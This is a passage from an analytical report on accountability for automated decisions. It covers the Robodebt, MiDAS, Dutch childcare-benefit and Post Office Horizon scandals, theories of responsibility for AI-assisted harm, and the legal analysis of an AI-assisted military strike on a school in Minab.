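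Most of these rights don't apply to intelligence and military systems. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people, but its memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes the command and control of military forces. The memo therefore almost certainly doesn't cover Maven. Intelligence agencies also don't have to follow the seven practices for their other AI, though OMB encourages them to. In Europe, the GDPR and the AI Act both have exclusions for national security.

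The exemption in the UK's 2025 Act is narrower. Police can withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision if, for example, they need to protect national security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The affected person may not know about this review and can't correct the facts, so its value depends on whether the reviewer looks for evidence against the decision.

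The US Constitution applies even to decisions the memo doesn't cover. In Latif v. Holder (2014), a federal court in Oregon used the Eldridge test in a case about the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. Officials, not an algorithm, put people on the list. The government wouldn't confirm that the plaintiffs were on it or explain why, and the court ruled that this violated due process. The government then began telling US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, where it thought this safe, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court accepted the new process in 2019, so a traveler may still have to answer an accusation without seeing all the evidence for it.

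## How wrongful debt and fraud findings were overturned

Benefit claimants in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and people who ran post offices in Britain, could appeal when an official computer system wrongly put them in debt or made them look dishonest. Some won, but the systems kept producing false findings, for about two years in Michigan and about 15 in Britain.

### Australia's Robodebt

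From July 2015 to November 2019, Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for past overpayments. Its software took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly across fortnights. It then compared this average with the income each person had reported for those fortnights and treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

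The benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so the average was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a hypothetical student earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims a benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. She earned $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the software assigns $1,000 to each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400, she appears to have been overpaid $300 a fortnight, or $3,900 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The errors tended to go against claimants because people usually claim benefits when they are earning less than normal.

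The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from a lawsuit by a former student, Deanna Amato, shows how Centrelink calculated a debt of $2,924.28 when it had overpaid her by $1.48. She earned $24,811 at a café in 2011–12. Centrelink divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight, then used that figure in place of the income she had reported. It also added a penalty of $291.10. The alleged debt was larger than the $2,882.20 in benefits Centrelink had paid her in that period, and the calculation included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing.

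Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, explains that only 7% of mismatches with tax data had previously led to debts, and only after Centrelink had verified the person's fortnightly earnings. Now people had to find payslips from as far back as 2010, sometimes from employers that had closed. Many paid because they assumed Centrelink must be right. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) point out that staff were instructed not to rely on the income a person had originally reported unless someone had verified it, though they could rely on averaged income.

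Amato didn't know she had a debt to disprove. Centrelink wrote to an address she had left in 2014, even after one letter came back marked "return to sender". An officer phoned twice, got no answer, and decided on the debt 53 minutes after the second call. Centrelink then took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87, which she learned from her accountant almost five months later. When she complained, officers did a "quality check" that removed the fortnight she had never been paid for but kept the average. Officers raised and rechecked the debt, but their instructions left them little to decide. Software automatically sent the tax office the order to take her refund.

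Lawyers had objected before the scheme began. The New Daily (2023) reports that legal advice in 2014 had warned that averaging would be unlawful. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can replace an agency's decision with its own, began rejecting debts based on averaging in 2016. Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. The Canberra Times gives the count made by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme: in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that averaging had produced an accurate debt, and in 114 it accepted the method. The 114 decisions didn't consider the relevant law. (A minister's figure, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is 424 rather than 431.)

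These rulings affected only the cases they decided. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so later claimants couldn't cite them. The government could have appealed to a level that published its decisions, but it never appealed Carney's rulings. Carney calls this "administrative non-acquiescence", in which an agency obeys a ruling in one case but keeps the policy that the ruling rejected.

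Losing these cases also cost the government little. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people, or roughly $1,970 each. If the 431 debts were of that size, losing all of them cost about $850,000. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person.

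Other checks failed too. In August 2018 a law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permitted, but nobody had the advice finalised. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated in 2017 without properly pressing the legal question. Carney calls this an "unforgivable mistake", but that judgment now seems harsh, because an anti-corruption inquiry has found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

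Amato sued in the Federal Court in June 2019. A month later the department asked her employer and bank for her earnings, which it could have done at the start, and the employer answered within a week. The department then cancelled the debt and repaid her. The case continued because her lawyers had also claimed interest on the seized refund and argued that the court couldn't decide that claim without deciding whether the demand was lawful. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) puts the interest at $92. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, conceded the case and agreed to court orders. In the orders, quoted by The Canberra Times, the court found "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

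Amato's case stopped the method, and the government later settled a class action over the debts. In Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the judge recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had already promised to withdraw the debts and refund what it had taken, and in the settlement it agreed to pay another $112 million. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. SBS notes that the settlement was reached without information the Royal Commission later uncovered, and that the claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024.

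The result was a second settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, with the first payments due between October 2026 and March 2027. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of $3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The government had expected the scheme to raise $2.1 billion.

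Nobody has gone to prison over Robodebt. In *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Point (2026) reports that one misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015 and the other misled the Ombudsman. Both had retired, and the commission found too little admissible evidence to establish criminal offences. It cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison.

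### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan went further in October 2013, when the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began comparing unemployment claims with other records and issuing fraud findings itself, some on claims dating back to 2007. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later admitted that no human had double-checked the findings.

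Fraud requires intent, so a mismatch between two records doesn't prove it. An employer may have typed the wrong date, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit also alleged that the system spread pay evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread it over a year.

Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found an error rate of 93%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says this rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, so it is not the error rate for all MiDAS findings. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure of 92%, based on appeals, only 8%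 of which upheld the fraud finding. That figure may overstate the overall error rate, because people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent.

A later and larger state review, which Robert Charette described in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which a person had some involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a process that involved a person.

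The people accused and their lawyers were the first to object. Many others didn't know they had been accused, because the agency sent questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their claims ended. When they didn't answer, the system could treat them as guilty. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people couldn't appeal in time. Some first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

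Group lawsuits overturned fraud findings that appeals had left in place. In 2015 the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several claimants sued in federal court, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that August. The plaintiffs' lawyer expected the February 2017 settlement to reverse fraud findings against more than 35,000 people, whether or not they had appealed.

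Compensation took much longer. A separate class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, also began in 2015, but the state disputed that it owed damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then announced a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but many of them couldn't claim. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the settlement covered only people whose money the state took on or after 9 March 2015, some 17 months after MiDAS began issuing findings.

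Four claimants also sued the contractors behind the software and settled for $180,000 in all, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. None of these settlements punished an official.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents qualified. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error and sent the riskiest to staff for review. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff who reviewed a case got no information about why the model had picked it.

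The score affected who came under suspicion, but a legal rule made the results ruinous. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €15,000, the benefit covered €12,000, and the parents could document only €14,500 of the payments. A proportional rule would have reclaimed 80% of the missing €500, or €400, but the tax office would have reclaimed the full €12,000. It also refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

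Some families came to the tax office's attention without the model. In the best-known group of cases, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and in 2014 stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. Removing the model would not have ended that practice or changed the repayment rule.

The families and their lawyer objected from the start. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation. Managers didn't act on Palmen's memo, and parliament didn't see it until October 2020.

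Appeals helped even less in the Netherlands than in Australia. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, so parents with small gaps in their paperwork generally lost. The tax office also failed to give judges complete files. The Council changed its position only in October 2019, after journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had spent many months forcing the release of documents. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

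The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, so the minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawfully using people's nationality, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. In late 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

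### The Post Office's Horizon software

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, which the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It didn't predict or rank anything, but calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as a debt owed by the self-employed subpostmaster who ran it, and often as evidence of theft or false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015.

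Some of the shortfalls existed only in the Horizon software. One fault came to light at a branch in Dalmellington in 2015. A subpostmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash, the screen froze, and each further press of the key recorded the transfer again. Horizon counted £32,000 and showed a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

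English law made such errors hard to prove. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing that requirement because it was burdensome for complex networks and did little to reveal errors. After the repeal, courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. This is sensible for a clock or a traffic light, whose faults are usually obvious, but a fault in a branch account could look exactly like a theft.

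A defendant therefore needed evidence of a malfunction, which was in records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. These included detailed transaction data and the Known Error Log, where Fujitsu's engineers described faults and workarounds. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial in 2010 and didn't get what they needed. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no court examined the software in their cases.

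Subpostmasters were the first to object. Alan Bates reported problems in 2000 and lost his branch in 2003. Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. The Post Office's helpline told some callers that nobody else had the problem, and the callers couldn't check this. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose known bugs. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but people already convicted didn't learn of the advice until 2020.

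Bates and 554 others sued together. The Post Office's lawyers at first questioned whether the Known Error Log existed, and then whether it was relevant. Once the claimants' experts obtained the log, they could match its entries to real shortfalls. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was far from reliable. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million. About £46 million of that went to lawyers and the investors who had funded the case, which left about £21,000 per claimant.

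The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. But the court had to consider each case individually. By January 2024, when a television drama made the scandal a national issue, courts had overturned only about a tenth of more than 900 related convictions. Parliament passed an act in May 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland passed its own. The government had paid more than £1 billion in redress by mid-2025. The Post Office's former chief executive lost her CBE, an official honour. Police said decisions on criminal charges would have to wait for the public inquiry's final report.

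The presumption has been slower to change. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, which didn't itself change the law, and suggested exempting routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any new rule. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall had earlier proposed a more useful test, under which anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known errors, audits and security controls. With such a rule, Misra's lawyers wouldn't have had to guess which bug to look for.

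### Why single appeals failed, and what worked instead

| | Individual challenges | What changed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Hundreds succeeded, unpublished | One public test case, then a class action |
| MiDAS | Many people missed the deadline, and most decided appeals succeeded | Pooled lawsuits and a state review |
| Dutch benefits | Courts upheld the repayment rule | Journalists and MPs, then a change of position by the top court |
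| Horizon | Courts presumed the software reliable | 555 pooled claims with access to error logs, then legislation |

People had a formal right of appeal throughout, so adding one would have changed little. An appeal settles whether the decision in one person's case was wrong. Even a correct ruling doesn't oblige anyone to review other cases, so an agency that loses only to the few people who appeal can still gain far more than it gives up.

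The other things a challenger needed depended on where the mistake was. Robodebt's mistake was visible in the calculation, so one claimant with good lawyers could expose it, as long as the government couldn't end the case by repaying her. Horizon's mistake was in another company's records, which were expensive to get. The £46 million in costs comes to about £83,000 per claimant, more than it would make sense to spend disputing a £20,000 shortfall. Pooling the claims made access to the logs affordable and disproved the suggestion that each subpostmaster was the only one with a problem.

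Journalists mattered most in the Netherlands, where the courts had accepted the rule. In at least three of the four cases, insiders gave correct advice early, but it stopped nothing for years because it reached only the organisation it criticised. It became influential once outsiders could read it. Somebody eventually succeeded in all four cases, so they can't show how often similar efforts fail.

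One remedy would be to require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal or to stop using the rejected method on anyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made a milder recommendation, that the tribunal publish significant first-level rulings and that officials alert senior staff to them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) found that none of the four agencies it examined had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions. As the Ombudsman was finishing the report, Australia's Department of Social Services announced that it would recheck debts affected by another method of spreading income across fortnights, following its own reading of the law rather than the tribunal's ruling of two months earlier.

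## Who answers when an automated decision causes harm

Robodebt ended in refunds, two settlements and two findings of corruption, but nobody went to prison. Whether this counts as accountability depends on the definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

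Accountability in this sense differs from causing harm and from deserving blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado caused two deaths but, according to Central Command, followed the rules. An officer who approves a strike without opening the target folder deserves blame even if the building turns out to be a depot. A new minister may have to answer to parliament for a predecessor's scheme without having caused the harm or deserving blame for it.

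Few forums have all the powers Bovens describes. The UN fact-finding mission that investigated the US strike on the school in Minab could judge it, but couldn't compel answers or punish anyone. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Congress can demand answers but can't convict anyone, and a court-martial can convict only if the military brings charges.

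Deciding who should answer is also hard when dozens of people contributed to a decision. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the whole organization to account, its head, every member equally, or each person for their own part. Judging each person's part requires the most detailed records, but only this approach would distinguish the analyst who identified the Minab building as a school from the commanders who reportedly went ahead despite warnings about old data.

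### Do learning machines leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers think that for certain harms, nobody could fairly answer. Andreas Matthias made the case in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
2. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control.
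3. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody is responsible.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. The programmers may have warned the military about the weapon's limits, the commander can't control which target it picks, and punishing a machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

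Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding reasons, criticizing a person's character and imposing a penalty. If one doesn't fit, another may. For example, a developer who doesn't deserve punishment may still owe the victims an explanation. Peter Königs argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that believers in the gap haven't convincingly explained when it occurs or why it would be so bad.

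The benefits scandals and the Minab strike mostly support the critics. People wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, chose nationality as an input to the Dutch risk model, and left the school listed in a database as a military site. As far as anyone has shown, none of these harms depended on a machine having learned something nobody could have foreseen.

People can still be responsible for harm when individual errors are unpredictable. Suppose a military force knows from testing that 10% of the buildings its software recommends as targets are civilian, and it acts on 1,000 recommendations. Nobody can foresee which of the buildings, about 100 in all, will be civilian, but whoever decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable can fairly be held responsible for that decision. If a supplier updates the model and the error rate doubles, whoever kept using it without new tests can be asked to explain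 why.

There could still be a gap in responsibility if a force tested and monitored its software properly but a new kind of error got through. As with the crash of a well-maintained aircraft, the victims' families may deserve compensation although nobody deserves punishment. John Danaher called this mismatch a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that people might look for a scapegoat.

### When the operator takes the blame

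Decision-support systems make it easy to find a scapegoat, because a person has approved each action. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

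One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but its indicator light went out because the light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, and they received much of the early blame.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants judged crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car.

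But Elish's cases don't show how common the pattern is, and in war the usual problem may be that nobody is punished. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, analyzed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. To their knowledge, no US service member has ever faced criminal responsibility for such a mistake.

Some operators also deserve the blame they get. An officer who approves 300 targets on a quiet day without opening any of the files can't fairly blame the software. To tell this officer from a scapegoat, an investigator needs to know what the screen showed, how many cases were waiting, whether the officer could have paused the strike, and what happened to colleagues who refused to approve one. If the officer had 20 seconds and an undated image, the people who designed the process bear more of the responsibility.

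### What counts as meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out to define the kind of control that would make it fair to hold someone responsible. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
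- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

An approval button does not by itself satisfy the tracking or tracing condition. Software that recommends the warehouse as a target fails the tracking condition if the commander wants to spare food stores but the model has no input that could reveal one. It fails the tracing condition if only the engineers know that its scores are unreliable in ports and only the officers know that the force uses it there.

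An auditor could test tracking by adding the aid agency's list to the target folder and seeing whether the recommendation changes. To test tracing, the auditor could ask the person named as responsible how often the software is wrong about buildings in ports.

The harder problem is deciding whose reasons the software should track. It can closely track the reasons of a commander who lowers the threshold just to fill a quota. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by requiring it to track relevant moral reasons, but someone must still decide what those are. For targeting, the law of war specifies many of them.

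Governments use the phrase "meaningful human control" more loosely. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement on autonomous weapons in September 2025. Australia was not among them. The US prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of Directive 3000.09.

### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule on faulty targeting recommendations is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Because these duties fall on people, a software recommendation is a defense only if relying on it was a reasonable way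 to verify the target.

How much checking is feasible depends on the time and means available. For a rocket launcher that appears during a battle, it may be one look at a live image. Far more is feasible for a building that has been in a database for years. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that data years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, since ordinary satellite images showed that the Minab building had become a school.

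The US has not ratified Additional Protocol I, so many of the relevant rules bind it only as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states.

| Rule | How it binds the United States |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57: verify targets and take constant care | As custom only |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 52: attack only military objectives, and presume in case of doubt that a school is civilian | As custom only. The US long disputed the presumption but put a similar one in its military manual in 2023 |
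| Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87: commanders must prevent and punish breaches | As custom only |
| Geneva Conventions, common Article 1: respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them | As a treaty |
| Hague Regulations of 1907, Articles 25 and 27: don't bombard undefended buildings, and spare certain others as far as possible | As a treaty, and through the US War Crimes Act |

States that accept the same custom can still disagree about what it requires. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, think an attacker needs accurate intelligence about protected sites before attacking. Under the Pentagon's manual, taking precautions is an active duty, but people are to judge targets in good faith on the information they have. An officer who trusts a wrong record might therefore meet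 the American standard but not the French one.

### When a mistake becomes a war crime

Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war, but whether it is also a war crime depends in part on the attacker's state of mind. An officer who approves a strike on a warehouse without verifying it, and later learns that it stored flour, could therefore have broken the law of war without committing a war crime.

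| What the officer knew | Did the force break the law of war? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Every feasible check wrongly indicated a depot (reasonable mistake) | Probably not | No |
| The officer didn't notice that the images were seven years old, but should have (negligence) | Yes | Generally not |
| The officer saw a warning that the building might now store food, and approved the strike without checking (recklessness) | Yes | Disputed |
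| The officer knew it was a civilian food store (intent) | Yes | Yes |

The dispute about recklessness is old. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", as the crime requires. Hathaway and Khan show that the International Committee of the Red Cross has taken the same view for decades. But the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The US military also generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, according to Kumar.

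### Where the experts differ on Minab

The main legal analyses of the Minab strike agree that US forces probably broke their duty to take precautions, but differ on whether anyone committed a crime.

Just Security argues that the known facts fall well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. It suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law instead. That charge covers negligence and is easier to prove, but it may not reach the people responsible. It applies only to uniformed service members, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the outdated record, employs many civilians. Prosecutors would also have to show that updating the record was a particular person's job.

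Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, agrees that failing to take precautions isn't a crime under the Rome Statute. He helped draft the document that defines the Statute's crimes, and writes that the drafters deliberately left this failure out because the standard seemed too vague. He argues that the failure is a crime under the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates the Hague rule on sparing buildings dedicated to "religion, art, science, or charitable purposes". The rule doesn't mention schools, but Rona argues that a school fits the description. This part of his argument is weak, because another article of the Hague regulations lists education separately from religion, charity, art and science. If he is right, a future administration could still prosecute, because the Act has no time limit for war crimes that cause death.

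The UN mission went further in its war-crime finding, treating the strike as an indiscriminate attack and basing the finding on recklessness. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target worse than negligence. In its view, the US acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

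In an April statement on Just Security, quoted by Kumar, more than 100 US-based international law experts were more cautious, calling the strike a likely violation that could also be a war crime if evidence showed recklessness. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

Evidence of what people knew is missing. An outdated database shows what officers should have known, but recklessness requires that someone was aware of the risk and went ahead. Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the failure was so apparent that it would be difficult to claim the targeting staff hadn't at least accepted the risk. This goes too far, because although the murals and playground would have been obvious to anyone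 who looked at a recent image, perhaps nobody looked at one.

The reported warnings about old intelligence are better evidence if investigators can show who read them, but a general warning is hard to apply to one building. Suppose commanders knew that about 2% of 1,000 targets were probably civilian. The risk for any one building is small, but the chance that all 1,000 are military is less than two in a billion (0.98¹⁰⁰⁰). A commander who approves the whole list is accepting about 20 strikes on civilian sites. Whether that is a "substantial risk" depends on whether a court assesses each building separately or the list as a whole. Assessing the whole list seems better when one person approved all of it and there was time to check each site.

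Bo notes that targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. She argues that if planners had such a setting and failed to use it, that would itself breach the legal duty to take precautions. But an opaque AI system could make it harder to find out who made the mistake.

Just Security raises a separate question about the missiles that hit the school after the first. If officers could see what the first had struck and could still stop the others, they had a duty to stop them. Investigators need the launch times, the images that came back, and a record of whether anyone could still abort the later strikes.

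### What commanders and states answer for

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. Under Additional Protocol I, a superior must have known of the crime or had information that should have made them aware of it. The Rome Statute requires only that a military commander "should have known", while a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. Just Security's analysis applies the conscious-disregard test to Minab's commanders, which seems to be the wrong test for military officers.

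The lower standard may make little difference, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest but careless mistake, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. However, prosecutors could charge a commander directly for personally approving the target list. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out.

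A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Its armed forces and the contractors it directs or controls act on its behalf, so the US would be responsible for an unlawful strike whether the error began with an analyst, an officer or a supplier's software. Hathaway and Khan explain that a state responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong.

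State responsibility suits automated decisions well because a victim doesn't have to find out which part of the pipeline failed. But it is hard to find a forum that can hear the claim. Iran used a 1955 treaty to sue the US at the International Court of Justice over attacks on its oil platforms, but that treaty ended in 2019.

### Discipline, compensation and suppliers

After the 2015 strike on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people but called the strike a tragic accident, not a war crime. It disciplined nobody after the 2021 Kabul strike. Discipline is quicker than a trial and can address carelessness that isn't criminal, but it does little to fix a bad database. Hathaway and Khan argue that prosecuting more people wouldn't reduce errors caused by faulty systems either. They would put more weight on the state's duty to correct those systems.

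The US sometimes makes ex gratia payments to victims, without admitting fault. The amounts have varied widely. In 1996, the US agreed to pay about $250,000 for each Iranian killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It paid $6,000 for each death at Kunduz.

In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the Department of War accepts that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It decided to pay nothing, calling payment "not appropriate" in each case without giving a reason. In Bovens's terms, the department has given an account without the justification that a forum could question. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because a table in the report lists 68 killed and 47 injured in one strike, while the text reverses these figures. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132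 civilians.

In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues for a more reliable system of compensation, in which states would pay for the harm they do to civilians in war even when the attack was lawful. Victims would have to show who hit them and what they lost, but not that anyone was at fault. For AI-assisted strikes, this would avoid years of argument about whether the software or the officer made the mistake.

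Crootof also expects states to take more care if they must pay for the harm they cause. Suppose half-hour checks on 1,000 targets cost $50,000 in staff time and prevent 30 wrong strikes that would each have killed two civilians. If the state owes $50,000 for each death, the checks save it $3 million in compensation. But the money would come from taxpayers, so commanders may not feel the cost unless it comes out of their own budgets. States might also come to treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. No state has adopted the system, and the states that fight most have the least reason to adopt it.

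Suing the supplier is even harder. Relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because US law protects the government from suits over combat activities and the court extended that protection to the companies.

American suppliers have another defense from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A company that sells the military its own commercial software might struggle to show that the government specified the faulty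 part. A company that hid poor test results from ports would lose this defense. The combat rule might still protect it, so a force should write duties to disclose faults and share test results into the contract.

In civil government, the state usually pays for the harm. The contractors who worked on Michigan's MiDAS paid less than 1% of what the state paid. An agency could recover more of these costs if its contract made the supplier pay for errors that the supplier knew about and concealed.

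### What the records and overrides must establish

Each of these accounts of responsibility depends on evidence that someone has to collect before the harm occurs.

| Account | What the records must establish | What the override arrangements must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Bovens's accountability | Who decided what, and why, in a form the forum can obtain | Approvals and refusals that carry a reason |
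| Responsibility gap | The known error rate, who accepted it, and who retested after an update | Someone to suspend the software when it makes a new kind of error |
| Moral crumple zone | What the operator saw, how long they had and what refusing would have cost them | A hold that operators can use without asking permission |
| Meaningful human control | Which facts change the recommendation, and who understands the software | That person to change or stop its use |
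| Article 57 | How old the evidence was, which checks were possible and which ones staff made | Suspension at any point until it is physically impossible |
| Recklessness and command responsibility | Which warnings reached whom, and when | A block that a named person can lift only with a signed reason |
| State responsibility | Which rule the state's forces or contractors broke | Any override the broken rule required |
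| War torts | Whose weapon caused the harm, and what the victims lost | Nothing in particular, because payment doesn't depend on fault |

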